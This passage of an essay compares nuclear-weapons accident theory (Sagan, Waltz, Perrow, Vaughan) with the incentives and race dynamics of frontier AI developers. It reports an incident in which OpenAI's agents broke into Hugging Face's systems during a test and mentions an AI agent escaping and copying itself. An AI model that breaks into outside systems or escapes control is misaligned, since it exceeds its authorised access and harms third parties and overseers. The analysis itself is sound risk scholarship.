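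Sagan's reasoning does not establish how often extra safeguards do more harm than good. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a guard force that grew whenever people felt unsafe. Security improved at first and then declined, because the force hired faster than it could supervise and so let in more infiltrators. Shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the site closer to the point where an infiltrator could do serious damage. Such a simulation can show that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but its results depend on its assumptions about guards. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show only that a site should choose its number of guards carefully, and that adding some might still bring a substantial benefit; Sagan acknowledged as much.

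### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The morning was unusually cold, and the cold had stiffened the two rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Hot gas escaped through the joint. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA officials questioned their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

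In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the history of the joint over several years. She came to disagree with the many people who had concluded that the managers knew the launch was unusually dangerous and went ahead because NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule.

The shuttle's designers assumed that hot gas would not damage the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had. They studied the damage, calculated that the ring could have lost more material and still sealed the joint, and classed the risk as acceptable. Later flights came back with similar damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm the calculation. Engineers came to expect damage that had once been a departure from the design. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original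 standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

By the night before the launch, the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers who doubted it was safe. NASA's procedures required engineering data, and the Thiokol engineers had a well-founded worry but no data that clearly linked cold to failure. In Vaughan's account, the managers who overruled them were following the rules and believed the risk was acceptable. She thought schedules mattered mostly because, over the years, they had shaped what everyone at NASA regarded as normal.

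Sagan accepted that the managers had not knowingly gambled, but thought Vaughan had not explained why nobody insisted on waiting a few hours for the temperature to rise. His explanation was that the managers relied on the second O-ring. In the passage that Farnam Street reproduces, he writes that all four senior Thiokol managers dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of it. They reasoned that if the first ring was slow to seal, the second would hold. But cold stiffened both rings, so the backup had the same weakness as the first.

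The two explanations fit together better than Sagan suggests. In December 1982 NASA stopped classifying the joint as redundant because tests had shown that the second ring might not seal under pressure. Managers kept calling the second ring a backup for three more years, which is itself a case of people growing used to a departure from the official standard. Perrow objected that Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power, since managers who wanted to please a customer had overruled the engineers who knew most about the joint. Perrow describes the meeting fairly, but his account does not show that the managers thought they were risking seven lives.

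Their beliefs matter for the argument with Waltz. A manager who knows he is gambling may stop if the penalty for losing is high enough. The same penalty has much less effect on people who have come to see the danger as normal, because they do not think they are taking a serious risk.

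## What does the nuclear record show, and how should a record without catastrophe be read?

No false alarm has led to a nuclear war, and no nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident. This record appears to favour Waltz. Sagan searched the American archives for events that had nearly caused such a war or explosion, and three of his main cases come from a single month.

### October 1962

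In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. For nearly two weeks the two governments were close to war, and American forces went on heightened alert.

Early in the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten long-range test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The air force had already scheduled the tenth for a test flight, and the base launched it over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on 26 October. President Kennedy did not know about the test, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Nobody had disobeyed an order, but Sagan writes in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that no one in the organizations responsible thought about how the launch might look to Soviet intelligence, which could have known about the other nine warheads.

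It is hard to say how dangerous this was. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks Soviet monitors would probably have noticed the warheads and could have taken the launch for the start of an attack. But Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), points out that Moscow had no early-warning satellite in 1962, so it may not have seen the launch. Either way, Kennedy had less control over his missiles than he thought.

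At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers seriously breached safety rules by improvising changes to their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own. When investigators looked into it after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide the breach from higher authorities. The officers had apparently put readiness first, as an alert encourages people to do. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, quotes the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair's point that making missiles easier to fire quickly on purpose tends to weaken the safeguards against firing them by mistake.

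The third incident came on 28 October, when the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had put in a test tape that simulated such an attack, and officers in the control room took it for a real one. Craig adds in *Testing Organisation Man* that a satellite had come into the radar's view just as the tape began. The officers discovered the mistake only after no explosion occurred in Tampa.

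According to Sagan, the military changed none of the relevant procedures after these incidents and repeated the same kinds of risky operations during a brief nuclear alert in October 1973. The clearest failure to learn involved the test tape. On 9 November 1979, NORAD again mistook an exercise tape for a Soviet attack, and seven months later a faulty computer chip caused another false warning.

### The bomber over Thule

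In the late 1950s the United States built a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, the Strategic Air Command would not know whether communications had failed or an attack had begun. NORAD therefore installed sensors at the base that would report a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command wanted confirmation from a source it controlled, so it also kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check whether the base was still there.

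The bomber carried hydrogen bombs because it belonged to a force that stayed in the air ready to retaliate. If it had crashed on the base and one of its bombs had exploded, the radar signal would have been lost, the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion and radio contact with the bomber would have ended. All three signs would have falsely pointed to a Soviet attack. Sagan found no evidence that anyone at the Pentagon or the Strategic Air Command had thought of this possibility.

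On 21 January 1968 a B-52 on this mission did crash. According to *Command and Control*, hot air from the engines set fire to rubber cushions blocking a cabin vent. The crew could not put out the fire, the plane lost power, and it came down on the ice seven miles west of the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion and so no false report of an attack.

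The bombs' design prevented the worst outcome at Thule, but engineers could not have relied on it completely. In 1961, a B-52 had released two hydrogen bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Borrie, one began its detonation sequence, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it. He adds that American weapon designers did not understand some of the ways a bomb might go off until at least the 1960s.

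The Thule case shows more precisely than Sagan's general warnings how a backup can create a new danger. Watching the base from the air was a sensible precaution, and an unarmed plane could have done it. The Strategic Air Command created the danger by giving the job to a bomber already carrying weapons for a different purpose. Civilian officials ended the airborne alert in 1968 after a series of crashes, but the command still planned to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

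### What outsiders could correct

Civilians had intervened successfully before. RAND's analysts got the vulnerable bomber bases changed by going over the heads of the officers who resisted, and Sagan found a similar pattern in the history of American missiles. Senior naval officers were reluctant to pay for missile submarines, which have since become the hardest part of the arsenal to destroy, and even submariners thought their job was to sink ships. Supporters inside the navy had to seek the backing of the civilian Killian Committee. The air force also neglected long-range missiles in favour of bombers, until the same committee called for them and Pentagon civilians threatened to give the programme to a new agency.

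Those disputes were about whether the weapons would survive an attack, but Borrie describes one about accidents. In the 1970s, scientists at Sandia National Laboratory wanted to add safety devices to existing warheads, and the air force resisted because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

These cases support outside review, with two reservations. The first is that historians hear more about outsiders who won than about those whom everyone ignored. The second is that the RAND analysts had accurate information and access to someone who could overrule the officers in their way, whereas the investigators at Malmstrom could not correct a problem that the evidence no longer showed.

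### Two later cases

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52, which was to take them to Louisiana for retirement. Six still carried nuclear warheads. The people who collected the missiles and those who loaded them failed to notice, and before take-off a crew member inspected only the six without warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana the next day and waited there for hours before ground staff noticed the warheads. The warheads were outside proper custody for about 36 hours.

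A nuclear explosion was very unlikely, but a crash could have scattered plutonium, and the warheads were poorly guarded against theft. Several checks had failed one after another, as Sagan would expect if each group relied on the others. The aftermath fits his account less well. He expected senior managers to protect themselves by blaming operators, but the air force removed several commanders as well as disciplining many junior staff. In June 2008 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, forced out the air force's civilian head and its top general, after it emerged that the military had also mistakenly sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan.

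The other case involved two of the newer nuclear states. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a missile that landed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres from the border. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India waited two days to admit the accident, which it blamed on a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An air force inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them.

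Both sides of the debate can claim support from this launch. Pakistan tracked the missile and did not retaliate, which is the caution Waltz expected of a country whose neighbour has nuclear weapons. But India fired the missile despite having every reason not to. The flight also lasted only a few minutes, which left Pakistan very little time to check, as Sagan had feared for rivals with a common border.

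### How Sagan used the evidence

Sagan used the two accident theories to make competing predictions about how the American forces would behave, and Borrie reproduces his list. For example, one theory predicted that people would learn from mistakes, while the other predicted that they would deny and misreport them.

He expected these forces to be a hard test for the pessimists because they were professional and under civilian control. Craig adds that preventing an accident had the highest political priority, that a failure would hurt everyone involved, and that the armed forces could isolate their members and train them to obey. If serious problems appeared even under these conditions, countries without these advantages could expect worse.

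American nuclear forces were a hard test of Perrow's theory only in that they were unusually well managed. They also had one of the largest and most complicated arsenals in the world and kept much of it ready for immediate use, which is where the theory says accidents should be most likely. Sagan therefore gave good evidence that discipline and money do not remove the dangers of such a system, but his evidence is weaker for a country with a few weapons in storage.

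Sagan had no accidental nuclear war to study, so he studied near-accidents, many of which were hard to find. Inkstick's *How Vandenberg Became a One Stop Shop for Peace Activists* credits him with first uncovering the Vandenberg launch. He also found drinking, drug use and mental illness among people who worked with nuclear weapons.

His method cannot produce an accident rate, because that would require counting every occasion when something could have gone wrong, including those when people did their jobs properly and nobody wrote a report. The list of incidents may also be incomplete, since people at Malmstrom altered the evidence of one of them. Even less is known about other countries, though Borrie quotes an expert who thinks the Soviet record looks broadly similar.

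Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, points out that the two schools used different methods. Sagan and Perrow worked largely from documents written after something went wrong. The Berkeley researchers spent days at a time on aircraft carriers watching ordinary operations. Accident files naturally contain failures, while a researcher on a well-run ship will see the crew correct many small problems. This difference in evidence may explain part of the disagreement between the schools.

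### What 77 quiet years can prove

Borrie retells Nassim Taleb's story of a turkey that grows more confident in the farmer with every feeding, until the farmer kills it on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving. The story is a fair warning about relying on past experience, but we can't use it to judge how much confidence to place in a record without catastrophe. Simple statistics can help with that.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, which made a nuclear war between two armed states possible. There have been 77 years since then without an accidental one. Suppose that the danger was the same throughout, at a rate of λ wars a year, and that each year was independent of the others. The chance of no accidental war in *T* years is then

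e^(−λT)

Statisticians commonly set the upper limit on the plausible rate at the value that would produce such a quiet period only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−77λ) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 3.0 ÷ 77, or about 0.039. At 95 per cent confidence, the record is therefore compatible with any constant rate from zero to about 3.9 per cent a year. The highest of these rates would mean an accidental nuclear war about every 26 years on average.

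| Constant rate per year | Chance of 77 years without an accidental war | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 2% | 21% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 5% | 86% |

The true rate could be far below 3.9 per cent. Lower rates fit the record better, but not by much. A rate of 0.1 per cent makes 77 quiet years only twice as likely as a rate of 1 per cent does. Someone who initially thought those two rates equally probable should now favour the lower one by two to one, which is not enough to settle the debate. Bringing the upper limit down to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 quiet years. Borrie remarks that most people would refuse to board an airliner with even a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing, and a 77-year record cannot show that nuclear weapons meet such a standard.

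The assumption of a constant rate is also unrealistic. The danger was surely greater in October 1962 than in most months of the 1990s, so the calculation gives at best an average over very different periods. The absence of catastrophe also depended on political conditions, not just on how well the armed forces managed their weapons. Cimbala thinks the superpowers avoided war partly because they remembered the Second World War and could both get most of what they wanted without fighting. A false alarm is also easier to dismiss when nobody expects an attack.

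The record is also harder to interpret because only survivors can examine it. Craig notes that if an accidental nuclear war proved the pessimists right, there might be nobody left to notice. This problem matters most for a war that would kill almost everyone. A smaller nuclear war, or a single accidental explosion, would have left plenty of witnesses, so its absence is more informative.

Craig argues that if rivalry between great powers continues, a nuclear war will happen sooner or later. This follows if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, because even a small risk becomes a near certainty over a long enough time. But if the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a twentieth every year, the chance of an accidental war ever happening would be only about 18 per cent. The long-term risk therefore depends heavily on whether organizations learn from their mistakes,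 and Sagan's evidence is most discouraging on that point.

### Lucky escapes or working safeguards?

Sagan thought the burden of proof should fall on those who expect nuclear weapons to be safe indefinitely, and that they should stop appealing to "a perfect safety record that never really existed". But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a reader could take his cases of near-accidents as evidence either of how lucky the world has been or of how well its defences worked.

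The disagreement is over how likely such an incident is to end in disaster. Borrie reproduces a 2014 list by Chatham House, a London research institute, of 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when nuclear weapons came close to use. If the list is complete, there was about one every five years between 1949 and 2014. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the average risk was about 0.2 per cent a year. If the chance was 10 per cent, the risk was about 2 per cent a year. All 13 ended safely, but this does little to decide between the two figures, because even at 10 per cent each there was a one in four chance that they all would.

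The list is also rougher than this arithmetic makes it seem. It mixes technical errors with crises that governments entered deliberately, such as the 2001–02 standoff between India and Pakistan. Several entries come from the Cuban missile crisis, so they can hardly count as independent.

The Union of Concerned Scientists partly supports both sides. An accidental explosion or missile launch requires several failures, and most past incidents involved only one or two, so many of them posed no serious risk on their own. But the failures were routine, and each one left fewer safeguards working. That matters most in a crisis, when people are hurried and confused and several failures may happen at once.

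The incidents differ in what stopped them from getting worse. At Thule the bombs' design prevented a nuclear explosion, which counts in favour of the engineers. At Goldsboro the last safeguard worked after others had failed, which is less comforting. At Malmstrom the officers did not use the power they had given themselves. Nothing on the American side stopped the Vandenberg launch, and its safe outcome depended on what the Soviets saw or how they interpreted it.

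Some cases are hard to classify. Krepon recalls that three officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 voted on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping depth charges, and that one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The requirement that all three agree was a safeguard, but it worked because of who was aboard, and another officer might have voted to fire.

How an organization responds to a near-accident is better evidence of its safety than the fact that it avoided disaster. A near-accident can make an organization safer if it leads to a lasting repair, but a similar one later suggests that the organization did not understand the cause or did not remove it. By that standard, NORAD's two tape incidents together are worse than either would be alone.

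### Would a small arsenal be safer?

In the 1990s the political scientists David Karl and Jordan Seng developed Waltz's idea that small arsenals are easier to control. They argued that Sagan had drawn his lessons from the superpowers, whose forces were enormous and ready to fire within minutes. A new nuclear state would have few weapons and few people handling them, so its leaders could supervise both closely. It could protect its weapons by hiding them rather than preparing to launch quickly, and could store the parts separately. In Perrow's terms, such a force would be less complex and less tightly coupled.

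The number of weapons makes an important difference to the risk of an accidental explosion. If we assume, for illustration, that the world had an average of 10,000 nuclear weapons over those 77 years, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about one accidental explosion a year per 257,000 weapons. That limit is again 3.9 per cent a year for 10,000 weapons, but only 0.04 per cent for 100. Each weapon in the smaller arsenal would have to be 100 times as dangerous for the two arsenals to carry the same total risk.

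Some new nuclear states' arsenals might well be much more dangerous. Iraq's bomb design was unstable, and Sagan also cites South Africa, whose engineers judged that their first device could not meet the safety standards they were drawing up. New nuclear states have often worked in secret, which limits both outside criticism and the full-scale tests that help engineers design safe weapons. The risk of a false alarm also depends very little on the size of the arsenal, because a government with ten missiles can mistake a harmless rocket for an attack as easily as one with thousands.

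Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studied the control of nuclear weapons, answered Seng that a country with a small force still faces the conflict between readiness and safety. With few weapons, it has more reason to fear losing them all in a surprise attack. Its leaders may respond by scattering the weapons or by letting officers fire without further orders, and both measures weaken the close supervision that Seng expected. Saddam Hussein had given officers that authority over his chemical and biological missiles in 1991.

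Karl and Seng are right about a state that keeps a few weapons in pieces under guard, and Sagan largely agreed. He wrote that safety problems would stay mostly dormant until new nuclear states deployed complete weapons. He recommended that the United States and Russia become more like some of these states, with very small forces, warheads stored apart from missiles, and civilian control. The remaining disagreement is whether a government would keep its weapons that way in a crisis.

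### Can either accident theory be wrong?

The Berkeley researchers objected to the role Sagan had given them. La Porte called his 1994 reply "A Strawman Speaks Up". Rochlin had already worried about the name "high reliability organization", because it suggested that the group had measured these organizations against some absolute standard. He preferred "reliability-seeking", since the group was interested in how people kept managing a difficult technology under great pressure. Bourrier doubts that Sagan invented the controversy, because the group had argued with Perrow in its own papers before Sagan's book appeared.

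Their objection weakens Craig's claim that Sagan's evidence of near-accidents in 1962 effectively disproves high reliability theory. The Berkeley group had never studied the Strategic Air Command or declared it highly reliable. The incidents do count against the view that strict discipline and generous funding are enough for safety, but that view is cruder than the one the Berkeley researchers held.

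Other critics doubt that evidence could refute either theory. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons in Perrow's case. However long a system runs without a normal accident, one may still happen tomorrow. Analysts can also draw the system's boundaries in different places, which changes whether an event counts as a normal accident. Bourrier mentions that the analyst Andrew Hopkins concluded that even Three Mile Island was not one. Silvast and Kelman still recommend teaching the theory because they think society keeps building dangerous systems as though it were false.

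Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's grid with accident records and found that it predicted them poorly. He had placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining, which the grid rated as safer, has a terrible accident record. Perrow had admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly by how often they failed, which would make his argument circular. Leveson and colleagues think he should have classified particular designs instead of whole industries, since engineers can build the same kind of system in safer or more dangerous ways.

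High reliability theory is also hard to refute. Its supporters chose organizations for their good records, and if one of them later had a disaster, a defender could say that the organization had stopped being highly reliable.

Sagan's claims about behaviour are easier to test than either theory's forecast of accidents. Investigators can check whether staff report their errors, whether a backup shares a weakness with the device it protects, and whether managers change a procedure after it fails. If NORAD had kept test tapes away from its live warning system after 1962, that would have been evidence against him. The air force's removal of senior commanders after Minot is evidence against him, at least on who takes the blame.

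## Do AI developers have the incentives that the optimists relied on?

Waltz expected states to guard their weapons well because they had so much to lose from an accident. The equivalent argument for a company is that a serious AI disaster would ruin the developer responsible, so its executives, who can see this, will take care.

### The case for trusting the companies

AI developers can lose customers after an accident. A business that lets an AI system read its files or run its software has good reason to drop the supplier if the system has just wrecked someone else's files or software. Victims can also sue, and insurers can raise their prices or refuse cover.

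Reputation also affects recruitment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says rivals then become much more interested in that practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but companies that compete for the same researchers do have reason to copy what attracts them.

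People at an AI company would also suffer in any general catastrophe. A factory owner can live upstream of the pollution he causes, but nobody at an AI company could move out of reach of a system that had escaped control worldwide.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a careful version of the optimists' argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They hold that the companies that develop and deploy AI should bear the main responsibility for preventing accidents, that market forces will often give them enough reason to do so, and that regulation should fill the gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after it lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax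 safety culture.

The Cruise example supports them, but the market did not work alone, since regulators took away the company's licence. A crash is also easy to trace to the car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue about how much harm recommendation algorithms do and companies have arguably neglected safety.

They also name three situations in which their optimism might fail: unusually fierce competition, a company so large that it "might take down civilization with it", and an obscure company's AI agent escaping and copying itself. They consider catastrophes of the last kind speculative. But these are the situations that worry people about frontier developers, so the argument is most convincing for smaller accidents.

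One recent accident shows these incentives affecting a developer. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) puts the computing cost of the investigation at between $4 million and $15 million. An OpenAI engineer said the company was slowing its research to improve security. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

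OpenAI was therefore sensitive to costs, as Waltz would have predicted, but it slowed down only after the accident. It probably worried much less about the computing bill than about its planned stock market listing, which could bring employees and executives millions or even billions of dollars. A listing gives them a reason to protect the company's reputation, but also to keep up with competitors until the shares are sold.

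### What replaces retaliation?

Waltz thought the threat of nuclear retaliation would make states careful with their warheads, but AI developers face no equivalent threat. Governments may one day threaten each other over AI, but a developer that has an accident faces lawsuits, lost sales and perhaps prosecution, and the company cannot lose more than it has.

An example with invented numbers shows why the ceiling matters. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and a $200 million precaution would cut its probability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. For society, the precaution is worth 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is five times its cost. But if the developer can lose at most $10 billion, the precaution is worth only $100 million to it, half its cost, so a developer that considers only its own losses will rationally decline.

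The same company would willingly pay $50 million for an equally effective precaution. Such incentives can therefore produce a lot of real safety work and still leave out precautions that society needs. Outsiders can't conclude that a developer is spending enough on safety just because it is spending heavily.

The calculation changes if the disaster would kill the developer's staff. Suppose the developer has 5,000 employees, each of whom would pay $100,000 to lower their chance of death by one percentage point. Together they would value the precaution at $500 million, more than enough to justify it. The staff's fear for their own lives may thus be a developer's strongest incentive, but it applies only to disasters that would endanger them. A cyberattack that ruined banks on another continent could do $100 billion of damage without hurting anyone at the company.

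### Why a race makes careful people less careful

A developer's staff may fear a catastrophe and still neglect safety if they think a rival will otherwise build advanced AI first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) developed the standard mathematical model of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster therefore hurts everyone equally, whoever caused it.

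Suppose that no team knows how capable any of them is, itself included, and that one team considers lowering its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The probability that its AI causes a disaster rises by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The team stops cutting safety when the two effects balance:

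se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). The table sets μ at 1, which means that a team can gain an advantage by dropping all its precautions equal to the gap in capability between the most and least capable possible teams.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | Chance if it is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
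|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 0% |
| Five | 80% | 60% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team's carelessness is less likely to matter, while the advantage from skimping on safety stays the same. Information can also increase the danger. If two fully hostile teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up.

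The model leaves out customers, courts and insurers, and its results depend on how much a team can gain by cutting corners. If skill matters far more than cutting corners (μ is at least *en*), no team cuts safety. Nobody has measured where real AI development lies on this scale. Still, the model shows that fear of a disaster, even one that would hurt every team equally, may not be enough to make competitors careful.

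In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to a period in which AI increasingly automates its own development. In the main scenario, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6 per cent. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow slightly and the chance would fall to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common limit would achieve. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed would also achieve less than expected, because the companies would respond by racing faster.

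These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that the companies would race at an assumed speed. If the racing risk is 25 per cent instead, a common rule cuts it to about 4 per cent, so acting together still reduces the risk, but by much less in absolute terms.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in a race. Its 338 participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often participants chose it. They chose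 it more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

That is some evidence against the view that heavier penalties produce more care. But the researchers had not planned the analysis of opponents' moves and race position in advance, so that result needs to be replicated. The players also risked only a small payment, while an executive may be risking the company.

### When companies ask to be slowed down

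In July 2026, employees of several leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei among the signatories. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, as Fortune (2026) quotes them, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wanted help because of "intense competitive pressure", which no company could ignore alone.

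In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei blamed commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom". He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but said that common limits on speed would need participation from other companies and support from government. Antitrust law is one obstacle. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that it might forbid competitors from agreeing to pause, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of it could discourage even joint safety testing.

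In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, and that Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since the September essay. Six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed.

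Optimists can find some support in this evidence. The people with most to lose recognised the danger before a catastrophe, asked for restraints on themselves and made some sacrifices voluntarily. But they also said that they could not be as careful as they wished while their rivals pressed ahead. Waltz's premise that people in charge are sensitive to what they could lose seems to hold, but it does not follow that they will take enough care. Nuclear states rarely faced this problem so directly, because a country could usually put better locks on its warheads without losing its deterrent. An AI developer that spends three more months on testing may lose its lead.

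David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but the makers of many small custom models cannot. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he had also asked in September why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive the race, but observes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

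Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did for six weeks. But if Gan's model is even roughly right, one company's restraint achieves only part of what a common rule would. His point about fixed costs is a good reason to exempt small developers whose models can do little harm, but a weak reason to exempt the largest ones. A market leader might ask for limits because it is worried or because it wants to protect its position, and we can't tell which from the request alone. Sacrifices a company makes without waiting for its rivals are better evidence of sincerity, and so far these have been modest.

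### Liability, insurance and penalties

An optimist who accepts all this would try to change the incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that dangerous races were common in mining, meatpacking and steamboats because companies could leave others to bear the cost of poor safety. The races ended once regulation made companies bear that cost. Liability is another way to make companies bear it, but a court could order the company in the invented example to pay $100 billion and still collect only $10 billion. Liability also depends on tracing the harm to its source and on settled law. Forlini reports that it was unclear whether American law would treat the acts of OpenAI's agents as the company's own.

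Compulsory insurance could remove the ceiling. An insurer covering the full $100 billion would expect to pay out $2 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it. If the premium reflected this difference, the company would spend $200 million on the precaution to save $1 billion in premiums. Such premiums would also partly answer Sacks, since the maker of a small, harmless model would pay very little. But insurers would have to find $100 billion after a disaster, and they have no history of AI catastrophes to price from. If they charged careful and careless developers the same, insurance would weaken the incentive to take care.

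The government could instead penalise a missing precaution before any disaster happens. The company in the example saves a net $100 million by skipping the precaution, so a fine of more than $100 million would change its decision if it were sure to be caught. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. A rule that bound every developer would also reduce the fear of falling behind, at least among companies the government can regulate.

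All these remedies assume that executives know what risks their organization is running. Suppose the company is fully liable for the $100 billion, but its leaders believe that the chance of disaster is 0.2 per cent and that the precaution would halve it. They will value the precaution at $100 million and decline it, just as the company with limited liability did. They decline because they sincerely think the precaution costs more than it is worth, not because others would bear the loss.

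Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, think an AI developer is more likely to fail by gradually accepting departures from safety standards as normal than through an "amoral calculator", a manager who knowingly trades safety for profit. They argue that warnings from safety staff may never reach the people who decide on a release. Their historical cases are all disasters, so these show how such a failure can happen but not how often it does.

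Better incentives can help executives learn about risks, because those who would be penalized for an accident have more reason to commission audits and listen to bad news. But if every reported fault brings a fine or a lawsuit, executives may learn less, because employees have a new reason to keep quiet, as the operators Sagan described did when they expected blame. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by punishing concealment more severely than honest error, and by holding executives responsible for risks that a reasonable inspection would have revealed.

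## Do AI developers have the features that accident theorists warn about?

Good incentives do little to help an organization that cannot see its own risks or act on them in time. Perrow expected complexity and tight coupling to cause this problem in some systems however hard people tried to prevent it, and Sagan added conflicting goals and poor communication to the causes. The first scholars to apply these ideas to AI wrote mostly about the organizations that use it rather than the companies that build it.

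*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argued that many AI applications might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) started from the Berkeley research instead and concluded that nobody should use AI where the people around it cannot form a high reliability organization. The South Wales police used face recognition to catch 234 wanted people at 15 public events, but the software also raised 2,451 false alarms. A police force can check each match before acting on it, but an officer whose body camera runs the same software cannot do so while facing someone who may be armed.

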